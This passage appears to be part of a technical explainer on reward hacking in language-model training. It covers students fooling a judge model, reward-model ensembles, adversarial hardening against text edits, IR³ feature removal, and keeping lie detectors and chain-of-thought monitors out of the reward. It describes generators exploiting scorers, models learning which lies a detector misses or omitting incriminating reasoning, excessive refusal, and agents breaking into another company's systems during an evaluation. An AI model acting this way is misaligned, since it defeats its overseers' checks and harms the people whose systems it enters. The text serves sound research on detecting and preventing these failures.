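DeepSeek's prompts for most domains told it to consider authorship and not general quality, so one might have expected the student to pick up only its mannerisms. To find out what the verdicts depended on, the paper altered 100 correct answers per domain in two ways. One used a fixed rule to make the answer wrong with as small a change as possible, such as adding 1 to the final number or replacing "==" with "!=" in a program. The other added a heading such as "Candidate response", which did not affect correctness.

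The table gives the average change in log *p*. The last column shows how often the correct version scored higher than the wrong one.

| Domain | Effect of an error | Effect of the heading | Correct version preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 1.25 | 0.67 | 91.5% |
| GSM8K | 2.51 | 0.78 | 98.0% |
| KodCode | 2.81 | 0.60 | 95.0% |
| Spider | 4.28 | 0.57 | 100.0% |

An error thus reduced *p* by a factor of 3.5 to 72 on average, while the heading changed it by a factor of about 2. The verdicts clearly depend on correctness. The evidence that they depend little on formatting is weaker, because adding a single heading is a mild test, and a student could change its layout, tone and length of explanation all at once. The edits to CommonsenseQA and GSM8K answers also changed the final answer but not the reasoning, so the judge may have reacted to the contradiction between them. On Spider,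 nearly a third of the edits were cruder, such as an added instruction to return no results.

When the paper sorted the student's answers during training by *p*, the share of correct answers rose from 31 percent in the lowest tenth to 88 percent in the highest on CommonsenseQA, and from 4 to 94 percent on Spider. The question about authorship ranked right answers above wrong ones nearly as well as asking the teacher directly whether the answer was correct, with AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.88 and 0.80 to 0.89 respectively.

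### Why fooling the judge helped

A strong model seldom makes the mistakes that a weak one makes, so an error is evidence that the weak model wrote the answer. On GSM8K, DeepSeek answers 96.3 percent of the questions correctly and the untrained student 55.7 percent. Suppose the judge considers the two equally likely authors and looks only at whether the answer is right. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the teacher wrote it is

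- 96.3/(96.3 + 55.7) = 0.63 for a correct answer
- 3.7/(3.7 + 44.3) = 0.08 for a wrong one.

The student can raise its reward considerably by answering correctly. It already gets more than half of the questions right, so GRPO only has to make correct answers more frequent.

The same calculation suggests that the method depends on the student being weaker than the teacher. If the student became as accurate as the teacher, both probabilities would be 0.5, and correctness would reveal nothing about the author, so only style could be rewarded. If the student became more accurate, a correct answer would be slight evidence against the teacher having written it. DeepSeek's verdicts need not follow this calculation, since nobody tells it how accurate the student is, and it may still attribute to itself any answer it considers correct. But every student started 26 to 41 points behind the teacher,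 so the experiments don't show what happens when the gap is small.

The judge must also be able to recognise errors. Unlike Damani and colleagues' discriminator for program repairs, DeepSeek could do this in all four domains, where answers are short and checkable. Its ability also depended on the exact question. In a more literal Turing test, DeepSeek was given the student's answer beside one of its own and had to pick its own. It assigned the same student answer 54 to 69 percentage points more probability when that answer came first. The paper did not use this version for training.

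Using a different judge gave a much worse result in mathematics. In single runs with OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini as the teacher, accuracy rose by 13.3 points on CommonsenseQA, 6.9 on KodCode and 15.6 on Spider, but fell by 22.7 on GSM8K. GPT-5 Mini judged 85 percent of the student's mathematics answers to be its own from the start, which left little room to reward better ones. By the end, the share was 88 percent. The student had also begun to write its final answers in mathematical typesetting code, which the scoring program rejected. The fall in accuracy therefore overstates the loss of mathematical ability, but the reward did not reflect the fall.

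The runs were also short. The students here wrote 8,000 answers, while Chi and colleagues' frozen discriminator failed after about 600,000 (about 300 updates, each with 256 prompts and eight answers per prompt). The learning rates and the share of weights trained also differed, so these counts don't measure how much each student changed. Still, a frozen discriminator that works for 8,000 answers may fail later.

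There were early signs of this. Between the first and second pass over the questions, the average *p* rose in all twelve DeepSeek runs, but the share of correct answers fell in two of them, by 3.9 points in one GSM8K run. On Spider, the average *p* for wrong queries rose from 0.36–0.40 to 0.47–0.49, so the student's mistakes were becoming more convincing. More than half of each domain's gain in held-out accuracy came in the first 500 of the 2,000 updates, and the student was often most accurate before the end of training.

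## Making the classifier harder to exploit

A discriminator can keep learning throughout a run because the training software can automatically label which texts the generator wrote. It can't label texts as harmless, true or well written in the same way, so a trainer who rewards one of those properties needs another way to keep the classifier reliable.

### Relabelling the newest texts

The most direct remedy is to collect human judgements of the generator's current output. The trainer pauses the run, samples new texts, has people compare them, retrains the classifier on the old and new labels, and resumes the run. Online preference learning repeats this cycle throughout training.

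Suppose a phrase occurs in one in a million of the original generator's texts, and the reward model wrongly adds 3 points to any text that contains it. A dataset of 60,000 comparisons covers 120,000 texts and has only an 11 percent chance of including the phrase. After some training, half of the generator's texts may contain it, so a few hundred new comparisons of its texts will include the phrase many times.

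If a phrase adds 3 points to a text's score, the reward model predicts that people will prefer the text to an otherwise equal one without the phrase σ(3) = 95 percent of the time. Suppose they actually prefer it 20 percent of the time. The derivative of the Bradley-Terry loss with respect to the score difference is the predicted rate minus the actual one, here 0.75, so retraining lowers the difference until the two rates match. They match at log(0.2/0.8) = −1.39, so the 3-point bonus becomes a penalty of 1.39 points. If a quarter of the labels were wrong at random, the preference rate in the labels would be 35 percent, and the penalty would be only 0.62 points.

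Ziegler and colleagues' summarisation experiment is good evidence that fresh labels help, because the generator with a retrained reward model beat the one with a fixed reward model, using the same total number of labels. The main practical burdens are the labellers' time and the delay while the run waits for them. New labels also only correct how the classifier scores tricks that the generator already uses. The classifier is frozen again between rounds, so the generator can learn to exploit another fault. New labels also cannot correct a mistake that the labellers share.

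### Scoring with an ensemble

A trainer can also use several reward models at once, called an ensemble, in the hope that a text that fools one will not fool the others. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine *k* scores R₁, …, R_k for the same text:

- the mean
- the minimum
- the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores, where λ sets the price of disagreement.

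The table shows how these work on three made-up texts, with three scorers and λ = 0.5. The first text is good, and the other two are bad.

| Text | Scorer 1 | Scorer 2 | Scorer 3 | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good text | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.99 |
| Bad text that fools scorer 1 | 6.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 0.6 | −0.84 |
| Bad text that fools all three | 4.0 | 4.2 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 3.99 |

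The mean ranks the text that one scorer overrates above the good text, because a single large error is enough to raise the mean. The minimum and the variance penalty rank the good text higher. The minimum works as long as at least one scorer doesn't overrate the text. But all three methods give the highest reward to the text that every scorer overrates.

Suppose scorer *i* gives a text the score R_i = V + S + e_i, where V is the text's true quality, S is an error that all the scorers share and e_i is scorer *i*'s own error. The shared error raises the mean and the minimum score by the same amount and doesn't change the variance, so no measure of disagreement between the scorers can detect it.

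Adding scorers doesn't help with the shared error either. If each scorer's error has variance *s*² and any two errors have correlation ρ, the error of the mean has variance

*s*²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*k*).

With ρ = 0.5, five scorers reduce the variance to 0.6*s*², and infinitely many would reduce it only to 0.5*s*².

Coste and colleagues tested ensembles in a version of Gao and colleagues' set-up built from open models. The generator had 1.4 billion parameters, most of the reward models had 44 million, and a gold model with 7 billion replaced human judges. Human annotators typically agree on only 60 to 75 percent of comparisons, so in some experiments the researchers reversed a quarter of the labels. Each ensemble had five reward models trained on the same data, which differed only in the random starting weights of their output layers and the order of the examples.

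With best-of-*n* sampling up to *n* = 12,500, ensembles raised the final gold score over that of a typical single reward model by about 30 percent when labels were clean and by up to about 75 percent when they were noisy. The gold score never declined when the ensemble used the minimum of its members' scores or penalized their variance, but it did decline when the ensemble used the mean and labels were noisy.

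With PPO, taking the minimum of several reward models' scores or penalizing their variance reduced overfitting, but did not stop it until Coste and colleagues added a small KL penalty (β = 0.01). A single reward model needed β = 0.2, and the generator then improved much less. With noisy labels, the variance of the reward models' scores rose about 2.5 times when the reward was their mean, but only about 20 percent when the reward included a variance penalty. This suggests that the generator trained on the mean was moving towards texts that some of the reward models overrated.

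These gains are large for reward models that differed so little. They imply that much of a small reward model's error comes from chance variation in its training run, which an ensemble can remove. But the gold model supplied the labels, so it can't expose errors that the reward models learned from it. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) later concluded, in their paper's title, that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, cite that paper and add that ensembles can require a lot of compute for large language models.

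The memory and computation an ensemble needs depend on the size of its reward models. Coste and colleagues say ensembles need relatively little computation, since fine-tuning several copies of a model takes far less than pretraining a larger one. They also found little benefit from using more than four reward models. Five reward models of 44 million parameters each are small beside a generator of 1.4 billion. Five as large as the generator would be a heavy burden, because each has to stay in memory and score every text. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) notes that the burden remains even if the reward models share most of their weights and differ only in small added matrices. It proposes estimating the uncertainty from a single trained reward model instead.

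A reward model's zero point is arbitrary, so the trainer has to put the scores from different reward models on a common scale before combining them. If one reward model's scores were all ten points higher than the rest, it would never supply the minimum. Penalising disagreement also discourages good but unusual texts. If five reward models have independent, normally distributed errors, their minimum is on average 1.16 standard deviations too low. This bias is harmless when it is the same for every text, but reward models tend to disagree more about unfamiliar texts, so the generator loses reward for originality as well as for exploiting the reward models.

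### Training the scorer on attacks

A trainer can keep a single scorer, search for texts that fool it, and train it on them. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, did this with search engines' ranking models and with reward models. A reward model fails their test if it scores an edited version of a reply that people rejected higher than the reply they preferred. Inserting an unrelated sentence into a good reply counts as a successful attack if it raises the reply's score at all.

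They attacked each reward model with four methods. Simple edits insert, delete or swap characters and words. Gradient-guided swaps use the reward model's gradients to choose replacement tokens. Plausible swaps take replacements from a separate language model that predicts missing words. These three methods tried 256 edited versions per step, kept the best 16 and continued for up to 512 steps. The fourth method inserts an unrelated sentence.

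To harden a reward model, they added a term to its ordinary loss:

*w* max(0, *r*(*x*, *y*′) − *r*(*x*, *y*))²,

where *y*′ is a damaged copy of the text *y* and *w* is a constant. The term is zero unless the damage raises the score. They also tried shifting the token embeddings slightly in the direction that most increases the loss, and training the reward model to withstand the shift. The combined method uses simple edits, gradient-guided swaps, inserted sentences and shifted embeddings.

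The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded against a 3-billion-parameter reward model, with the average number of steps in brackets. Failed attacks count as 512 steps. The last column shows accuracy in predicting preferences on unedited replies.

| Training of the reward model | Simple edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Plausible swaps | Inserted sentence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
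| Ordinary | 93.3 (98) | 95.3 (94) | 99.3 (49) | 2.33 | 63.3 |
| On gradient-guided swaps | 73.7 (226) | 68.3 (258) | 97.0 (76) | 2.04 | 63.2 |
| On inserted sentences | 85.0 (163) | 92.0 (142) | 97.7 (74) | 0.03 | 63.4 |
| Combined | 62.7 (276) | 64.7 (272) | 97.0 (83) | 0.03 | 62.9 |

Hardening the reward model made attacks slower and sometimes made them fail, with almost no loss of accuracy. Protection against one attack carried over only partly to others. A reward model trained on gradient-guided swaps remained nearly as vulnerable to inserted sentences, and attacks using plausible swaps succeeded at least 96 percent of the time against every version. Some of those successes may not be errors by the reward model, because a search that replaces dozens of words with plausible alternatives and keeps whatever raises the score might turn a wrong answer into a right one.

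Tamber and colleagues then trained generators on the reward models. Generators trained on the hardened reward models tended to have a lower KL per token at the same β. Another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, compared the 8-billion-parameter generators' answers to 1,774 prompts. At β = 0.02, it preferred the generator trained on the hardened reward model in 46.1 percent of comparisons and the one trained on the ordinary reward model in 39.9 percent, and called the rest ties. At β = 0.01, the figures were 46.3 and 42.6 percent. Both differences are statistically significant but modest. The ordinary reward model had also produced a generator that beat the untrained one, so in these runs hardening improved a reward model that was already useful.

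The judge is a held-out classifier, and may favor confident or detailed answers as the reward models do. The lower KL does not depend on the judge. It is consistent with the generators having found fewer tricks to move towards, though a hardened scorer might also provide a weaker signal. A more heavily hardened reward model predicted preferences slightly worse than the ordinary one on held-out data, yet Gemini still rated the generator trained on it as better. This suggests that accuracy on ordinary texts does not fully predict how well a reward model holds up when a generator is trained against it.

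Hardening adds computation while the reward model is being trained, since each text needs damaged copies, but none when the generator trains against it. However, the trainer has to guess the attacks. A generator writes new replies rather than misspelling words in a rejected one until it scores well, so it may find padding, flattery or invented detail that no edit in the training set resembles. Tamber and colleagues describe a method by Bukharin and colleagues (2025) that imitates the generator more closely. It trains a second generator to write poor, unusual replies that the reward model scores highly, then trains the reward model on those replies.

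### Finding and removing the exploited features

*IR³* tries to work out what a generator that has finished training learned to exploit. The method needs samples from the generator before and after training, but it doesn't need the reward model.

Like DPO, Beigi and colleagues' method infers the reward from how much training has changed each text's probability. It estimates this change with a separate network. The network receives one reply from the trained generator and four from the original, all to the same prompt, and learns to give the trained generator's reply the highest score. Its scores are in effect a reconstructed reward.

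They tested the reconstruction on versions of Llama-2-7B trained with five known reward models. The rank correlation between the reconstructed and real rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. (The paper's introduction gives 0.89 as the minimum, which its results contradict.) The two rewards also agreed on about 91 percent of the texts in the top tenth, where exploitation is most likely. When they trained new generators on the reconstructed rewards, GPT-4 preferred the new ones to the originals 46 to 49 percent of the time, so the two were about evenly matched.

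Next, a sparse autoencoder splits the network's last layer of activations into many features, of which only a few are active for any text. Because the network computes its score as a weighted sum of those activations, the score becomes a sum of contributions from individual features:

R(*x*, *y*) ≈ Σ_i ω_i f_i(*x*, *y*) + *c*,

where f_i is how active feature *i* is and ω_i is its weight. Beigi and colleagues compare each feature's average contribution on known examples of reward hacking with its usual contribution. They flag a feature if it raises the score on those examples and is more than two standard deviations above normal. For a generator that had learned to write long answers, this flagged 22 features, which a language model summarised as verbosity, restatement, caveats and padding. For one that refused too much, it flagged 19, including stock refusals and hedging.

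The flagged features' total contribution separated hacked from normal texts with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.91, compared with 0.68 to 0.72 for the original reward. Beigi and colleagues then repaired the generators in four ways. They trained on the unflagged features alone, subtracted the flagged features as a penalty, or capped the flagged features' average contribution. In the fourth method, they had the generator write several replies and trained it to imitate the one that scored best after the penalty. The gold scores below come from an experiment with a known true reward, and the refusal rates come from a separate experiment on excessive caution.

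| Training | Gold score | Proxy score minus gold score | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO on the original reward | 3.52 | 1.86 | 23.4% | 89.8% |
| With more KL regularisation | 3.78 | 1.42 | 18.2% | 88.2% |
| Unflagged features only | 4.21 | 0.62 | 10.8% | 90.8% |
| Flagged features penalised | 4.38 | 0.41 | 8.2% | 91.2% |
| Flagged features capped | 4.35 | 0.45 | 8.8% | 90.9% |
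| Selection and imitation | 4.12 | 0.71 | 11.5% | 90.2% |

All four repairs did better than KL regularisation on every measure. The comparison favours them, though, because they used labelled examples of the faults that the tests measured, and the KL run used none.

The method takes a lot of work. The reconstruction kept improving up to about 50,000 pairs of replies, and three of the four repairs need another round of PPO. Selection and imitation achieved about 80 percent of the gains with half the computation. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that the repair comes only after a flawed training run, and that someone has to supply roughly 100 to 500 examples of the fault. Nobody can supply examples of a trick that has gone unnoticed. The repaired reward is also a new frozen classifier, and a generator that loses reward for familiar caveats and padding may learn wording that activates none of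 the flagged features.

### Keeping a detector out of the reward

All these remedies make a scorer safer to train on. A trainer with a good detector can also leave it out of training and use it only to check the result.

Suppose a lie detector catches 90 percent of lies and wrongly flags 1 percent of honest answers. If a share *f* of a generator's answers are lies, the detector flags a share

0.9*f* + 0.01(1 − *f*).

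If a detector catches 90 percent of lies and wrongly flags 1 percent of honest answers, a trainer who has kept it out of the reward can use the share of answers it flags to estimate how often the generator lies. For example, if it flags 1.9 percent of answers, about 1 percent of all the generator's answers are lies. This calculation fails if the detector supplied the reward, because the generator may have learned which lies it misses, and the catch rate may no longer be 90 percent. If the catch rate fell to zero, a generator that lied half the time would have only 0.5 percent of its answers flagged, and would look better than a perfectly honest one, which would have 1 percent flagged.

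One detector therefore can't fully serve for both training the generator and checking it for lies. The reward depends only on the detector's score, so an honest answer and an undetected lie with the same score get the same reward. A low flag rate after training could mean that the generator lies less or that its lies are no longer detected. Using the detector only for checking keeps its scores informative, but the generator doesn't learn what training on it would have taught. The trainer then has to address any lies the detector finds in another way, such as correcting the data or tasks that rewarded them.

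Cundy and Gleave recommend using one detector for training and another for checking. This is a compromise, and how well it works depends on how much the detectors' errors overlap. The reserved detector still catches 90 percent of the lies that escape the training detector if their errors are independent, but none if it misses all the same lies. Ensembles have the same problem with shared errors, so the reserved detector should have different training data or, better, a different kind of input.

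A model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, is one such source of evidence. A model that plans to cheat may write down the plan before acting on it, and a monitor can look for this. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. If the reward also depends on the reasoning, the model can earn a higher reward by leaving out incriminating thoughts and cheating anyway.

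OpenAI addressed this in its September 2026 guidelines for reinforcement learning, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, the guidelines include a rule that automated graders, the models whose scores feed into the reward, should not see the trained model's step-by-step reasoning. They also recommend adjusting graders to penalise models that try to exploit their test environments. OpenAI thus proposes to train against cheating that shows in a model's actions and to use its reasoning only for monitoring.

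The separation is easy to break by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes how graders saw the reasoning in some of the training of recent OpenAI models. Redwood examined OpenAI's evidence that this had not damaged monitorability and mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis.

Monitoring also requires extra computation. After the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during an evaluation, OpenAI expanded its use of classifiers that read a model's activations at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that this adds an estimated 20 percent to the computation needed to run the models.

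Even a detector that never supplies a reward can become less reliable. The same weights produce a model's reasoning and its answers, so a reward for answers alone may still change how the model reasons. Activations can shift too, as they did in the bluffing experiments. A trainer who keeps a detector out of the reward therefore needs to label some new texts from the trained generator and measure how many lies the detector catches.
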